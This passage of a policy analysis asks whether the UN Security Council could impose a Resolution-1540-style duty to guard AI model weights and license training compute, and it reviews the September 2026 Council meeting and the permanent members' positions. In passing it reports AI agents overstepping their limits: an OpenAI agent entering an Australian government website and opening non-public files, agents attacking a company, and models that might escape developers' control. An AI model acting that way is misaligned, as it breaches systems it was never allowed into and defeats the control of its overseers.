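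Verification would be difficult mainly because a year without reported thefts is weak evidence that the controls work. Inspectors would have to test the controls directly, for example by trying to rent a cluster under a false identity or hiring specialists to attack a server that holds a dummy weight file. Governments would have to let outsiders run these tests and share at least some of the results, and they have refused to accept such conditions under Resolution 1540.

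All five premises also have to be true of the same item. But weak states matter most for weights, while control and checking work best for compute. The premises therefore support a universal duty most clearly for data centres that hold covered weights or rent out enough chips to produce them, because these sites involve both items. The duty could require every state to license such sites before allowing them on its territory. A state with none would have little to do until someone proposed to build one.

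Even then, the conclusion follows only if the benefits justify the burden on lawful users. The Security Council could mostly assume this in Resolution 1540, because almost nobody has a legitimate need for a private nerve agent. Under an AI mandate, the claim would need to be defended each time the technical body added a model to the list.

### Old faults and new ones

Some weaknesses in the AI version come from Resolution 1540, and better drafting could fix several of them. The Council could replace "appropriate effective" with a specified level of security. It could put the control list in an annex that binds every state, with a technical body to update it. It could also make reporting binding.

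The Stimson Center points out that the resolution also formally gives all its requirements equal weight. An AI version could rank them. A country with no covered cluster might need only a law against theft and unlicensed transfers, and an official who can answer questions from abroad. A country that hosts large data centres would also need inspections and customer checks.

Drafters could also strengthen the part on contact with industry. Resolution 1540 only asks governments to inform companies of their obligations. Germany has gone further. It has held conferences since 2011 to involve industry in carrying out the resolution, and held a 2023 meeting with regulators and academics that dealt with intangible transfers of technology. This work would have to be central for AI, because a few private companies hold most of the weights and the logs of who has opened them.

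A stolen copy of model weights leaves no gap in an inventory, and a state cannot recover weights once they are published. Better drafting cannot fix either problem. AI also raises other problems of its own, because a list of dangerous models would go out of date within months, customers can use a model without ever holding it, and an agent can cause a breach that nobody intended. Drafters can limit the damage by requiring protection in advance, regulating services separately and making operators responsible for their agents. There would still be less evidence of compliance than nuclear inspectors get from weighing plutonium.

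The definition of a non-State actor belongs in both groups. It did limited harm in Resolution 1540 because treaties already restricted most states' own weapons programmes. An AI resolution with the same definition would require governments to police companies and criminals but would leave governments' own training programmes almost untouched. To close that gap, the Council would have to restrict what states themselves may train and publish, whereas Resolution 1540 did not restrict states' own weapons programmes.

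## Whether the Security Council would adopt an AI mandate

As of early December 2026, the Security Council looks very unlikely to adopt a binding mandate on model weights or training compute. The United States rejects global regulation of AI, Russia objects to the Council taking the lead on it, and either could veto a resolution. A narrower resolution on AI that helps terrorists make biological or chemical weapons has a better chance, but the version most likely to pass would add little to Resolution 1540.

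### Two possible threats to the peace

Before adopting a binding resolution, the Council would have to find under Article 39 of the Charter that AI poses a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, so in practice the Council decides what counts as one. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and urges the Council to clarify them.

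The paper explains that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct could be attributed to them. An AI system's developer, its user and the rented servers it runs on may be in three different countries. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) adds that investigators can trace a cyberattack to a particular device and still not know who ordered it. This is a serious obstacle to imposing sanctions on a culprit, but a smaller one to adopting a general rule like Resolution 1540, which accused nobody.

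A finding of a threat would have to concern what people could do with weights or chips, because holding them is not hostile in itself. A narrow finding would be that non-State actors could use certain models to make weapons of mass destruction. The Council declared the spread of those weapons a threat long ago, so it would only need to add that some models make the weapons easier to obtain. France made a similar argument in September 2026, when it told the Council that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

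The evidence for that extra step is mixed, since the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners. But the Council does not have to meet a court's standard of proof, and in 2004 it acted on only a few examples of terrorists trying such weapons.

The broad version would be that developers could lose control of AI systems themselves. Its supporters can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and an intrusion in Australia. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and opened non-public files. Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes an unnamed European diplomat who said that algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war, and who considered this clearly a matter for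 the Council.

The Council can find a threat to the peace even when there is no hostile actor, as it did for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in Resolution 2177 of September 2014. But Ebola had already killed thousands of people, and the resolution did not invoke Chapter VII. The known AI incidents were computer break-ins, and a skeptical government could argue that ordinary criminal law and better company security are enough.

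Supporters of early action reply that waiting for proof is dangerous. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Security Council Report also argues that some risks may become fully visible only after companies have deployed a technology widely. This is a good reason to take precautions but a weaker reason to impose permanent duties on 193 states, because nobody can yet say how large the danger is or which duties would reduce it.

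The two findings would also justify different duties. The narrow one would support requiring states to guard weights that have shown dangerous abilities in tests. The broad one would support controls on training, which would have to cover licensed companies and governments as well as criminals, since a developer with official permission can also lose control of a model. This wider coverage would close the biggest gap in a text copied from Resolution 1540, but it would also restrict programmes in the United States and China, which both have a veto.

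### From 2023 to the meeting of 23 September

The Council first met on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China said the technology must not become a runaway horse, and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people (Minfin, *ИИ может выйти из-под контроля*, 2026). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in December 2024, and South Korea convened a debate in September 2025.

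On 31 December 2025, four of the Security Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement promising to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. In it, they took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Slovenia's term ended that day, and those of Denmark and Greece end in December 2026, leaving France as the only signatory on the Council.

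France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. Four outside speakers briefed the members:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models and ways for states to verify what they are told, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).
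- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities with governments and the operators of critical infrastructure.
- Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for a shared definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
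- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face supported stronger disclosure standards but defended open models, because he regards unequal access to powerful AI as the biggest risk. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

According to published accounts of the meeting, none of the four asked for a duty on every state to guard weights or license compute. Amodei's proposed ban comes closest, but it covers what people do with a model, not who can obtain one. It would also add little new law, because Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already cover most of that conduct. Amodei's proposals on testing and verification would change more, and governments would find them much harder to accept.

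Altman and Bengio want incident reports, which could support a later mandate because states would learn how often thefts and escapes happen. The reports would also be easier to agree on, because a government can report an incident without letting a foreign inspector into a data centre.

### The positions of the permanent members

The United States objected most firmly to international rules. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. He also said the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international discussion must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios wanted the UN to help governments share good practice and build their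 own expertise.

This rules out a global regulator but not every text on weapons. The United States drafted the first versions of Resolution 1540. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The administration also restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, so it accepts that access to some models is a security matter, but it wants to make decisions about access itself.

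Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected mainly to holding the discussion in the Council. He said that Western countries dominate it and might impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He wanted specialised forums to handle the subject, with the UN's new permanent body on cybersecurity discussing AI-enabled cyberattacks and a group of government experts in Geneva discussing military AI. He also wanted any dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments, and each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

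Some of this objection is convenient for Russia, which has a veto in the Council and can block a consensus elsewhere. Russia has also opposed texts outside the Council. In 2024 a General Assembly committee approved, by 165 votes to 2, a draft on military AI that mentioned the risk of proliferation to non-State actors. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. But the complaint about representation is fair, and many governments made it about Resolution 1540 in 2004.

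China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight for development and security. He also accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews. China therefore supports international rules in general but would probably oppose any that resembled American export controls. A duty to withhold weights could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, which have won them users around the world.

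France and Britain were the most favourable. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Ed Miliband, his British counterpart, said that governments must make AI companies transparent and prepare for accidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Neither minister is reported to have proposed a Chapter VII resolution. France might also hesitate over strict limits on publishing weights, since Mistral, its leading AI company, publishes the weights of many of its models.

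The Council discussed technology again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive said that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack. António Guterres told members that armed groups as well as states could now obtain some military AI capabilities, and that the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over technology from destabilising peace. Xinhua reports that he wanted governments to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to work towards a framework with independent oversight. The General Assembly created both bodies, and Guterres did not ask the Council to write the rules itself.

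### Which text could pass

No government has put such a draft to a vote. The estimates below are inferences from the five permanent members' 2026 statements and past votes.

| Possible resolution | United States | Russia | China | France and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that Resolution 1540 applies when someone uses AI to make the weapons, and asks for reports | Might accept | Might accept if it creates no new body | Might accept | Would probably support |
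| Requires every state to guard weights on an international list | Would probably veto | Would probably veto | Would probably oppose limits on open models | Might support |
| Requires licences for large training runs, with outside inspection | Would veto | Would probably veto | Unclear | Might support |

The American and Russian objections both reflect a preference for making decisions about AI at home. Resolution 1540 suits that preference better than a treaty with inspectors would, because it lets each state choose its own laws. A sponsor could try to rescue the second text by dropping the international list and letting each state decide which weights to guard. But a government could then leave its own leading company's models off its national list, which would repeat the main weakness of "related materials".

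China's support would probably depend on a guarantee that states could not use the resolution to justify export bans. The preamble to Resolution 1540 has similar language on peaceful cooperation, but China has still complained about export controls in the 1540 Committee. China might ask for a firmer commitment this time, such as a promise of access to AI for developing countries. The United States is unlikely to agree to that in a binding text.

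Such a promise would also matter to the elected members, whose votes the sponsors would need. In the 2025 debate, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. For a government with no frontier laboratory, a duty to guard weights would bring costs at home and might reduce its access to foreign models, so it has little reason to vote for one without something in return.

Even the first text in the table is far from certain to be adopted. Sponsors might hope that no permanent member would want to be seen vetoing a text against terrorism, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution against placing weapons of mass destruction in space, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. The United States and Japan had proposed the draft, thirteen members voted for it, and China abstained.

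A disaster could change these positions quickly, as the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to Resolution 1373 within weeks. But a smaller shock may not be enough. The United States opposed global rules in September even though OpenAI's agents had attacked an American company two months earlier. Rules written in a hurry would also probably address only the disaster that prompted them. After an attack with an engineered virus, for example, members might regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA before turning to model weights.

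Without such a shock, the Center on International Cooperation expects the Council to adapt its existing arrangements, because it finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a body for AI. It recommends regular briefings and more attention to AI in the work of existing expert groups. For access to weights, the obvious starting point would be the review of Resolution 1540 due before December 2027. The 1540 Committee could examine how states treat AI models that might help someone build a weapon. Any of the committee's fifteen members could block this too, and Russia has already objected to bringing digital topics into the committee's work.

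### Routes around the Council

Groups outside the Council each lack something it has. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the European Union made a declaration on human control of AI, but it is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories could still agree on common security rules for weights and require any company that wants to use their data centres to follow them. That would protect the copies stored in those countries, but the original files would mostly be elsewhere.

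The dialogue between the United States and China, by contrast, includes the two countries that matter most, but so far it is narrow. Before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, the two sides had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Korea Times. Such notifications would be useful if a model escaped or somebody stole its weights, but they would not oblige either government to prevent the incident.

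Bilateral talks could also lead to a Council resolution, much as private talks among the five permanent members led to Resolution 1540. If the United States and China agreed on a definition of a dangerous model or a stolen weight file, they could take it to the other three permanent members. Russia would find it harder to block a proposal that China supported than a purely American one.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. China presents it mainly as a way to share AI technology and coordinate rules. It could attract many of the developing countries that resent American controls, and its members could agree to guard model weights. But they are unlikely to negotiate restrictions through an organisation founded to widen access, and American companies would probably stay outside it.

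The General Assembly includes every state but can only recommend. Which states vote together on AI also depends on the text of the resolution. The Republic reports that the Assembly approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with Europe, Russia and China all in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel, which the US delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate.

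The Assembly's members split differently over the Russian draft on AI governance. Brazil, India and China supported it in committee in November, according to 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), while the EU, Britain, Japan and others joined the United States in opposing it. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, probably with 47 abstentions, a figure EconoTimes takes from the UN's press release.

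Support for or opposition to that draft is weak evidence of how a state would view a mandate on weights. The draft covers civilian AI and development but not military uses. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the text prejudged a separate UN process. Mexico voted for the draft but wanted other countries to respect the mandates of the existing panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue. A proposal to restrict access would face these practical objections as well as political ones.

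The Assembly could still help over a longer period. The Center on International Cooperation argues that when states keep repeating a principle, such as "meaningful human control", in UN debates and resolutions, it can gradually become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Custom also requires states to act on the principle because they believe the law demands it. Hardly any government yet requires developers to guard weights from theft, so this route could take decades.

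Treaty negotiations under the UN might not be much faster. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg that talks on autonomous weapons grew out of a 2013 UN human rights report. After the October 2026 vote in favour of negotiating binding rules, governments put off the discussion until 2028, according to 72news. Armies already use the weapons under discussion, whereas talks on model weights would start with less agreement about the danger. The best open models might also surpass the models on any proposed list several times before the talks ended.
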